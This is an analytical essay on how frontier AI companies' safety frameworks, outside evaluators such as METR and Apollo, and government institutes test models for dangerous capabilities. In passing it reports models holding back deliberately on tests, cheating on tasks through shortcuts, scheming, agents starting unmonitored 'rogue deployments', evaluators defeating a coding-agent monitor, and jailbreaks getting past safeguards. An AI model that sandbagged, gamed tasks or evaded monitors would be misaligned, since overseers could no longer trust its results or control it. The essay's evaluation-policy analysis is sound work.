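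However, there was some overlap between the donor and the advocates of frameworks. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for help framing its September proposal. The same small circle was supporting evaluators and thinking about policies, so a shared worry about advanced AI plausibly produced both.

Governments are the other main candidate. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had promised to test their systems before release, with independent experts doing some of the testing. The companies also agreed to test for self-replication, as METR pointed out in its proposal. So they had promised to test for dangerous capabilities two months before any of them had a framework. In September Anthropic added capability thresholds and a promise to pause if a model crossed one, which the July commitments did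 not include.

Anthropic acknowledged that the measures it applied to its current models overlapped substantially with what it had promised the White House, and said it had drawn on emerging policy proposals in the UK, EU and US. The British government published detailed guidance on "responsible capability scaling" that October, according to *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of the guidance with Anthropic's policy by the research institute IAPS. The guidance came after the policy, but officials and companies had been discussing the idea at the same time, so it is hard to say which side influenced the other.

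Some of what later became law also has roots outside company frameworks. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities, invite outside scrutiny and use the results to decide how to release a model. It suggested 10^26 computing operations as an initial threshold for identifying which models to cover, the figure California later used in SB 53. The paper, whose authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called such safety practices "nascent". Even without company frameworks, legislators would have had a proposal for mandatory testing to work from.

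### What the order of events leaves open

The dates show which evaluators existed before the frameworks, but they show much less about what caused evaluation capacity to grow. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team about two months before it published the Preparedness Framework, and that order is consistent with two explanations. The company may have decided to adopt a framework and then assembled the team to carry it out, or it may have formed the team because its models were improving, and the team may then have written the framework.

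The same difficulty affects the whole field. In the three months after Anthropic's policy took effect, OpenAI announced its team, governments met at Bletchley, the UK founded AISI, and OpenAI published its framework. Any of these could have led to more testing in 2024, as could better models. Separating their effects requires knowing what companies planned before they adopted their frameworks and what the people in charge changed afterwards.

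## How frameworks affected testing inside companies

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of a framework. He began advising Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite that Anthropic published in February 2026. He published a long personal account of what the old policy had changed the same day.

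The clearest gains he describes are in protection rather than testing. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) on chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without the policy or something very like it. He also thinks the policy led the company to build up its security capacity more aggressively. On testing, he writes that there was already a lot of interest in dangerous-capability evaluations in 2023. He hoped frameworks would make companies connect test results to specific threats, and he sees some success. As models' scores rose, companies acknowledged more risk and invested more in safeguards, when they might have just written new tests.

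If Karnofsky is right, the policy did less to create testing than to give it influence on decisions.

### How the policy changed behaviour at Anthropic

His main example is ASL-3, the protections against weapons misuse and model theft that Anthropic applied when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The protections against weapons misuse are meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise.

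The main technical defence against misuse is classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritised this work largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that other companies' platforms offering Claude ran the same checks. Many of these people had other work to do and their own views on what was dangerous.

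The policy helped in fairly ordinary ways. Anthropic had stated the goal in public, so everyone at the company knew its leaders supported it. A Responsible Scaling Officer worked across departments on decisions that could affect the goal. Missing it would also have been embarrassing. Karnofsky thinks these factors gave the policy most of its force, more than the threat of a pause did.

Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that writing it exposed the weakest parts of the case. Later, when someone proposed changing how the classifiers worked, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

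The results for security were more mixed. Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against skilled employees who already had access to the model. The company put a lot of work into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, and Karnofsky worries that more routine security suffered.

The threshold probably created some demand for testing too. Anthropic's quick biology tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they didn't show that it was dangerous, so the company supported an extensive laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. The trial is the best evidence in Karnofsky's account that a threshold gave Anthropic a reason to pay for a test, because it was directly relevant to whether the company's models needed expensive safeguards.

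Anthropic's official review of the old policy largely agrees with Karnofsky's account. It lists stronger safeguards, similar policies at other companies and influence on legislation among the policy's successes, but not a larger testing programme. The two accounts aren't independent, because the review announced the rewrite that Karnofsky had led.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and takes significant responsibility for removing the commitment to pause from its policy, so it suits him if the policy's useful parts never depended on that commitment. His criticisms of the old version also support the case for the new one. His statement that companies were already interested in testing is more convincing because, as a designer of frameworks, he would gain by crediting them for that interest.

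### Why an expensive threshold can bias a test

The old policy's higher thresholds would have called for much more demanding protections, which people generally understood to include defending Anthropic's models against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years.

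Announcing that a model had crossed a capability threshold could have done Anthropic great damage. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and also to say that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, though he is not a neutral judge.

A framework gives a company a financial reason to test its models if it puts the burden of proof on the company. As a simplified example, suppose a safeguard costs $10 million, a test costs $1 million, and there is an even chance that the test will clear the model. If the company must apply the safeguard unless it can show that the model is safe, testing cuts its expected cost from $10 million to $6 million. If it needs the safeguard only after a test finds danger, testing raises its expected cost from nothing to $6 million. But the whole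 saving in the first case comes from the chance of clearing the model, so the company also has a reason to prefer tests that models tend to pass. That preference grows with the cost of the safeguard, and a long pause would cost more than almost anything else.

Staff can make a model look safer without falsifying results. They can stop elicitation early, allow the model fewer attempts, set a lenient threshold, or treat an ambiguous score as reassuring. Anthropic was willing to apply ASL-3 safeguards on ambiguous evidence when it found the burden reasonable. It might have been less willing if the same evidence had required it to stop training models. Karnofsky expects risk assessments to be more honest now that the commitment to pause is gone, but a company may also have less reason to fund tests when less depends on the results.

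### Whether test reports support their conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued in mid-2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to explain why their test results meant their models were safe. OpenAI's o3 did well on one biology test and matched or beat experts on three more. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of weapons, with no human scores for comparison.

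Stein-Perlman's criticism of Anthropic concerns its ASL-3 decision. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might need the new protections but that Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, did not. It mentioned pass marks for many of its tests but didn't explain most of them, and he considered at least two absurd. Outsiders could see that Anthropic had acted on its threshold but couldn't check why it treated the two models differently.

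Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR had got 0.51 from the previous version, although Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. On its only test of AI research, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, then about 0.72 when it gave the model several attempts.

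Some of these choices are what Karnofsky's account would predict. Anthropic had planned to allow ten attempts at AI research tasks but allowed only one. It said that, with Sonnet 3.7, one biology test was no longer hard enough to rule out danger, then used the same test for its next models without repeating the warning. But haste could also explain these choices, and Google DeepMind's correction made its own model look more capable.

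Companies have since improved their reports in some respects, judging by the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared several biology scores with those of PhD scientists and allowed up to twelve attempts at each hacking challenge. It also explained that it placed the model below its Critical threshold for hacking because the model could not independently produce a complete working attack on a hardened real-world target. For its recent Gemini models, Google DeepMind reported open-ended questions and expert red-teaming as well as multiple-choice tests of weapons knowledge, and it used METR's software to elicit performance on RE-Bench. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed the lower of two weapons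 thresholds, and kept protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

Stein-Perlman's main complaint still largely holds. The Future of Life Institute found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic based its conclusion that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research on how fast its models were improving and on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, which drew on conversations with employees. Anthropic still ran the usual research tasks, but did not use the results to make the decision.

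Trials with human participants have become less common too. Anthropic measured how much Opus 4.6 helped people with biology tasks but did not repeat this for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not reported a randomised trial of this kind since GPT-5's system card. These trials are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring what a model would add to a person's abilities.

### Companies with and without frameworks

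The index can also be used to compare companies that have frameworks with companies that don't. A panel of experts graded each company on how well it assesses risk. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it leaves out GPT-6 Astra and other later models.

| Company and model | Published framework? | Biology and chemistry tests | Hacking tests | AI research tests | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
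| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | None reported | One public benchmark | None reported | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | None reported | None reported | None reported | F |
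| DeepSeek, V4 | No | None reported | None reported | None reported | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | None reported | None reported | None reported | F |

All five companies with frameworks report tests for dangerous capabilities, and the other four report almost none. This is weaker evidence for frameworks than it looks, because the index relies mostly on what companies disclose. A company that publishes a framework is probably also more inclined to publish test results, and DeepSeek or Alibaba could be running tests in private.

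Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, has no framework, but it appears to have told the institute that it had fine-tuned its model to test for deception or autonomy. This is a demanding form of elicitation. OpenAI did not use it for GPT-5.5, arguing that testing a version without refusals was enough for a model it hosts itself.

xAI has a framework but tests relatively little. For Grok 4.1 it reported results on biology and chemistry questions, two hacking benchmarks, and tests of dishonesty and sycophancy. It did remove the model's safeguards before testing for dangerous knowledge. But it reported nothing on AI research and did not assign the model a risk level, and one of the institute's reviewers saw "gaping holes" in its assessment. The institute cites three pages of xAI's model card for these tests, and more than fifty pages of Meta's report on Muse Spark. Page counts are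 a crude measure, but a difference that large suggests that having a framework doesn't guarantee much testing.

In 2024, before Meta had a framework, Stein-Perlman found that the company ran some dangerous-capability evaluations, but with limited scope and very poor elicitation. Meta published a framework in February 2025. It then said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and hacking risks, but did not share the results. By 2026 its reporting was much more detailed. It found that Muse Spark might reach its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and released the model only with safeguards it judged sufficient.

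Meta's testing improved some time after it introduced its framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed that the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI changed after a change of leadership, which could also explain the better testing. Muse Spark is also more capable than Llama 4, so Meta had more to test for.

### Separating the framework from the company

Companies that care more about safety are more likely both to adopt a framework and to test. They would probably test more than their competitors even without frameworks, so the pattern in the index can't show how much testing the frameworks caused.

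Companies can differ widely after making the same promises. An older study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used 30 yes-or-no criteria to score all sixteen companies that had signed those commitments, and counted only what each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, with an average of 53%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published red-teaming that covered every kind of risk named in the commitments.

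In the study by Wang and colleagues, companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the others 41%. Apple signed a year later than OpenAI, and the study measures disclosure more than the quality of tests, but the promise itself can't explain differences this large because every company had made it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices were a better fit for the commitments. The same could easily be true of companies that adopted safety frameworks early.

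Stein-Perlman's 2024 ranking also suggests that testing did not simply result from frameworks. He put Google DeepMind's tests slightly ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, although its framework was the newest of the three. He endorsed the ranking only weakly, but DeepMind, which had been building tests well before it had a framework, was at least keeping up with the companies that adopted one earlier.

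A company's country also matters. None of the three Chinese companies in the index has a framework, and the Future of Life Institute suggests that this may be partly because companies in China look to government standards and expect less from voluntary promises. China has no binding national rules on assessing the most extreme risks from AI, though government guidance calls for regular testing, including for loss of control. The Chinese companies' lack of published tests could reflect what their government asks of them as much as their lack of frameworks. That explanation doesn't apply to Mistral, which is French.

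Comparing how one company tests for different risks avoids most of these problems, because the company's leaders, money and general attitude to safety stay the same. Anthropic's framework did not require a decision about Opus 4.7's hacking ability, but Anthropic still tested the model on 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing known software flaws, and on attacks against the Firefox browser. It also ran two tests of political manipulation that no threshold required. These examples show that a company doesn't need a threshold to test for something it is worried about.

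OpenAI is the opposite case. It removed the persuasion thresholds in its first framework in April 2025, and the index found no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5, though OpenAI tested the model at length in the subjects that still had thresholds. OpenAI may have dropped both the thresholds and the tests because it had stopped worrying about persuasion, so this doesn't prove that the change to the framework ended the tests. But the two cases suggest that thresholds influence which dangers a company tests for, mainly where it has no other strong reason to test. Companies do have other reasons to test for hacking, since customers pay for models that are good at finding software flaws and companies have to protect themselves from the same skills.

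### The people who do the testing

OpenAI's Preparedness team was unsettled even before the disputed report that the company disbanded it in July 2026. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in July 2024 and was advertising for a new head in December 2025. The company was running extensive tests on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, so it still had people who could do the work, whether or not it had disbanded the team. The tests don't show whether it kept the same specialists or gave them as much independence as before.

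At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team does much of this testing. The company was red-teaming for weapons risks before it had a Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy's effect on staffing is easier to see in the Responsible Scaling Officer and advisers such as Karnofsky, whom Anthropic appointed to run it. They help turn test results into decisions. But Karnofsky warns that safety staff often do much of the work a framework creates, so badly chosen requirements can take them away from more important projects.

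AI companies with safety frameworks don't always have safety teams, and some companies without frameworks do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for dedicated safety teams, although neither company has a framework. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which has a framework. A team with "safety" in its name may spend most of its time on everyday misuse, so these findings are weak evidence of how many people test for catastrophic risks.

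Outsiders have few ways to find out how well a company staffs its testing. Wang and colleagues looked for documents showing that a company's trust and safety team had adequate resources or real authority, and found them at only two of the sixteen companies they scored, Google and Inflection. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, got no credit on this point. A company could lose many of its testers and still publish long system cards, and outsiders might not notice until the tests got worse.

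## Who runs and pays for outside evaluation

Outsiders do about a third of the evaluations that AI companies cite in their system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to their evaluators and funders. It found that 68% were internal. The other 32% is about 166 evaluations, or slightly more than two per system card.

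Few organisations carry out outside evaluations, and the same ones work with multiple developers. In some cases, the developers help fund them. The other funders are mostly a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments. The study found that funding was significantly more concentrated than expected by chance.

The comparison with chance is necessary because some funders would recur even if they chose evaluators at random. If ten evaluators each got two funders at random from a pool of twenty, on average about seven funders would support nobody and about five would support two or more evaluators. A test for concentration measures how often random allocation is at least as concentrated as the real one. If it rarely is, chance is a poor explanation, but the pattern could still have arisen without coordination. Few donors worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so the same ones would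 recur even if they never spoke to each other.

The study could only count links that evaluators and funders disclose. METR, for example, sorts information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies into six confidentiality levels and refers to unreleased models by codename (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Missing links could bias the results in either direction. Unpublished tests would make the outside share look too small. Undisclosed small donors would make funding look too concentrated, while money that passes through an intermediary could hide a common source and make funding look more diverse than it is.

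A count of evaluations also says little about their depth. A few days of prompting and a months-long investigation might each count as one.

### METR

METR's website lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, about half of that on pay, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Donations made up 99.7% of its income, and it reported none from selling services.

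METR's first large institutional grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the grant, which METR shared with the research institute RAND. METR received about $17 million, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*. METR's other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AISI. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

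METR's funding has since grown. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. That is more than eight times what METR spent in 2024, though donors may pay the money over several years and METR plans to expand.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments. Its founder, Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it used to be open to donations from AI company employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. It now refuses those donations too. It accepts free model access and what it calls "significant free tokens", and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

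METR lists 15 reports on particular models from March 2023 to September 2026. It produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and the other three without company involvement. OpenAI's models appear in nine of the 12.

METR's list of reports has a gap from November 2025 to June 2026, but the list omits some of the work for which METR had the deepest access. In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company seemed much more promising for judging this kind of risk than testing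 one model at release.

### Apollo Research

Apollo started in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. It specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It tested OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024 and ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*.

Unlike METR, Apollo charges for its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It refuses payment that depends on the result and turns down other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company may not take part in that company's evaluation.

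In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. Philanthropists still pay for Apollo's governance work and some of its research. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved two future or existing board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

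Apollo now also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents for dangerous behaviour. Its first intended customers include companies developing the most advanced agents, and Apollo evaluates some of those companies. Apollo would also benefit commercially if its research convinced people that agents need monitoring. Apollo's published rules cover grants and investments from the companies it evaluates, but don't mention product sales.

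There is no sign that the product has distorted Apollo's findings, and the two kinds of work can help each other. In September 2026, after a similar pilot with Anthropic, Apollo tried to defeat OpenAI's system for automatically reviewing its coding agent's actions. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Apollo found vulnerabilities and is working with OpenAI to fix them.

### The smaller specialists

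*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular among a small number of private evaluators, many of which focus on particular risks. SecureBio and Irregular tested Astra's biology and hacking abilities. RAND's work on evaluating AI systems focuses mainly on misuse, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for examining how models behave.

This specialisation helps to explain why the same evaluators appear repeatedly in system cards. A company that needs an outside opinion on biological weapons has few evaluators to choose from, so losing one could leave a whole subject without outside evaluation.

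Funding for related organisations is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that built a software benchmark with METR, received $8.5 million in April 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a further $22.7 million from the same donor in October 2026. METR's list of funders doesn't include Coefficient Giving, and Apollo has clients and investors, so both now look better able to survive losing that donor than they would have in 2023.

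### What evaluators can see

Evaluators' results depend heavily on what companies let them do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it and time to use both.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
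| 1: black-box | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning, including from versions without refusals or filters | Minimal, such as the system prompt, broad training topics and brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days |
| 2: grey-box | Also fine-tune the model and see how likely it was to produce each token | Substantial, such as detailed descriptions of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
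| 3: white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal states, and train it towards a goal of the evaluator's choice | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

A model that fails a test, such as breaking into a computer, may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, lacked a necessary tool, or held back deliberately. With good black-box access, the evaluator can read the model's reasoning and try a version without refusals. Grey-box access lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on similar tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears. With white-box access, the evaluator can also look for internal signs that the model is holding back.

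A short test can also miss a capability by chance. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, an evaluator who has time for 20 attempts has a 67% chance of seeing none succeed. With 200 attempts, that chance falls below 2%. An attacker who can easily tell when an attack has worked can keep trying until one does, which would take 50 attempts on average. Evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers can find some of these rare successes without running hundreds of attempts.

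Evaluators often get much less time than Charnock and colleagues recommend. Even level 1, the lowest of their three levels, requires 20 business days, because the EU's Code of Practice treats that as appropriate for most evaluations. Some of the best-known outside tests did not meet this requirement. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely design new ones, fix a broken setup or repeat a failed run.

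Companies have reasons to limit access. Evaluators could leak information about how to defeat a safeguard, or work out details of a model's design from its token probabilities. They may also carry knowledge from one client to a competitor, and company staff have to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and other standard precautions can handle most of these problems, and that level 2 is "clearly within reach". They found no case of outsiders getting white-box access to a closed model, so the evidence for the benefits of such access comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

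### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

Even evaluators with good access to a model can learn little from a poorly designed test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises evaluators to say exactly what claim a test supports. A test of a model's maximum ability needs the strongest realistic setup, while a comparison between models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for each. A test of safeguards should use the best attack a realistic opponent could mount.

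The setup includes the scaffold, which OpenAI calls the harness. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts available to the model. A larger token budget also helps. In an AISI hacking test, a tenfold increase improved performance by up to 59%. OpenAI wants evaluators to report when scores are still rising at the token limit.

Besides refusals and recalled answers, the playbook warns of impossible tasks and models that underperform on purpose. A model may also cheat by exploiting shortcuts. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a human expert about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's staff reviewed the runs and excluded successes achieved by cheating.

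Most of the advice in OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators would make a dangerous ability harder to miss, even though OpenAI has an obvious interest in how outsiders test its models. The company gives evaluators its own guidance on drawing out a model's best performance, and since GPT-5 it has let METR and Apollo read models' reasoning in tests. It also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding product, which is a sensible minimum because users will rely on the same software. However, the playbook doesn't promise evaluators any minimum amount of time, so they might know how to run a good test but be unable to finish it.

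### What frameworks added

Philanthropists were paying evaluators before any company had a framework and would probably have continued anyway, though frameworks may have led them to give more. When Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for grants to improve capability evaluations, it mentioned the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments. It reasoned that promises to act if a model reaches a threshold depend on accurate tests. But it said the same of other ways of governing AI based on its capabilities, so it would have had a reason to fund tests even if there had been no frameworks.

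Commercial demand is harder to attribute to the frameworks. Apollo says the market for its evaluations is growing quickly, and some of its clients have frameworks that mention outside testing, but those clients also sell models in the EU, where the Code calls for it. Illinois's SB 315 creates further demand by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The law also requires them to publish a framework, so company frameworks may have indirectly helped create this market. An auditor could check compliance without testing a model, though, so the law may create more work for compliance auditors than for people who test for dangerous capabilities.

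Money can't replace access to a developer's models. A donor can pay METR's entire staff, but only OpenAI can let them test an unreleased OpenAI model.

Three of METR's reports had no company involvement. They cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and neither developer has a published framework. METR had the staff, money and methods to test the models, and it did not need the developers' permission because they had published the weights. So most of what METR needs for testing does not depend on the developer having a framework.

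The main difference was timing. METR published its reports on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 six or seven weeks after the models came out, when anyone could already download them. It published its reports on GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, all done in partnership with OpenAI, on the day each model came out. Only the tests done with OpenAI could have affected whether or how the company released its model.

The comparison fits the idea that frameworks lead to early access but doesn't prove it. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and all five have frameworks. But all five are also large American companies, or part of one, with reputations to protect, while the developers whose models METR tested on its own are Chinese. OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access before either had a framework. Google DeepMind has had a framework since May 2024, yet METR's list has no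 report on a Gemini model. Frameworks probably gave companies already willing to work with METR a reason to do so repeatedly, but they did not make every company equally open.

Frameworks may also have given evaluators new things to examine. METR has reviewed the assessment of risks from automating AI research in the risk report that Anthropic produces under its RSP. Without the RSP, Anthropic might not have written down an argument for outsiders to check.

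### Disputes over independence

Companies control access to their models, so evaluators depend on them even when they refuse company funding. This dependence became a political problem in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies host embedded evaluators such as METR.

In the New York Post, Barrabi's *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists* (2026) attacked METR for its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. A week later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety evaluators to the people the group believes censored social media. Both criticised METR over support for open borders, which has no obvious bearing on whether METR measures models correctly. The connection to effective altruism is more relevant because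 many people in the movement worry about AI catastrophes, and evaluators and donors who share that worry may be too ready to see danger in an ambiguous result.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges notes that an accountant would normally be disqualified from auditing a former partner or housemate. METR, with about 35 employees, is also much smaller than Anthropic, which could stop working with it at any time.

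Free tokens are worth money, as SE Gyges says, since they are the companies' main product. METR can't pay salaries with them, but losing them would make its research much harder. The argument about donations is weaker. SE Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and that Coefficient's main donors have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof. If this account is right, the grant shows how an intermediary could make funding look more diverse than it is.

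*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left the company for METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating models.

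The replies are reasonable, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. An evaluator that needs expert staff will recruit from the companies it tests, and its employees may later want to work there.

The resulting bias could run in either direction. An evaluator might soften a finding to keep its access. But Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have also benefited from somewhat frightening results, which make their models look powerful. The more such results seem to serve a company's publicity, the less policymakers will trust them.

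METR still had access to government after the attacks. On 30 September, its president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI agent incidents (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that evaluators have proposed common rules on access, on payment that depends on results, and on when staff must step aside. Other proposals would change who pays. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a separately governed administrator would pay evaluators for reaching agreed milestones, without seeing their findings.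 A company could then no longer reward a favourable result with another contract, but it could still refuse access unless a law or an enforceable agreement required it.

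## How durable government testing has proved

Government institutes don't rely on donors or clients, but the British and American ones need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, just as METR does. They also depend on politicians. Joe Biden's administration founded the American institute, which has needed the support of Donald Trump's administration since January 2025.

### The British institute

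AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its total staff at roughly 100 in May 2026. The two staff figures are slightly inconsistent, but either would make AISI about three times the size of METR.

AISI has outlasted the Conservative government that founded it in 2023. Labour kept it after taking office in July 2024. In February 2025 the institute changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security", but it still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of this work and reported that developers' safeguards were improving but every system tested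 was still vulnerable.

The AI Security Institute also keeps publishing research. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists two biology studies from 26 October 2026 alone. One examined whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. The other found that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it.

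An institute's budget affects what it finds, as well as how many models it can test. In July 2026, AISI warned that cheap tests can make a model's hacking skills look weaker than they are, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An institute with less money might therefore rate the same model as less capable than a better-funded one would.

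### How a joint test works

In autumn 2024, Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for joint testing before its release. Each institute ran its own tests, and together they covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks and got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic alone decided to release the model. It did so on 22 October, and the institutes published their joint report four weeks later.

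Institutes need more than the version of a model that customers will use. AISI also asks for a helpful-only version, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model. It wants to talk to the company's testers and see their results so that it can compare them with its own. This access is close to the middle of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

AISI described three tiers of testing in its account of its first year. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If they turn up something worrying, AISI spends one or two weeks on methods that need more human effort, such as having experts probe the model. A large jump in ability could justify several weeks of expert work and perhaps a trial with human participants. AISI had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, enough time for little beyond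 the automated tests. AISI considers it an open question how often quick tests miss a danger that slower ones would find.

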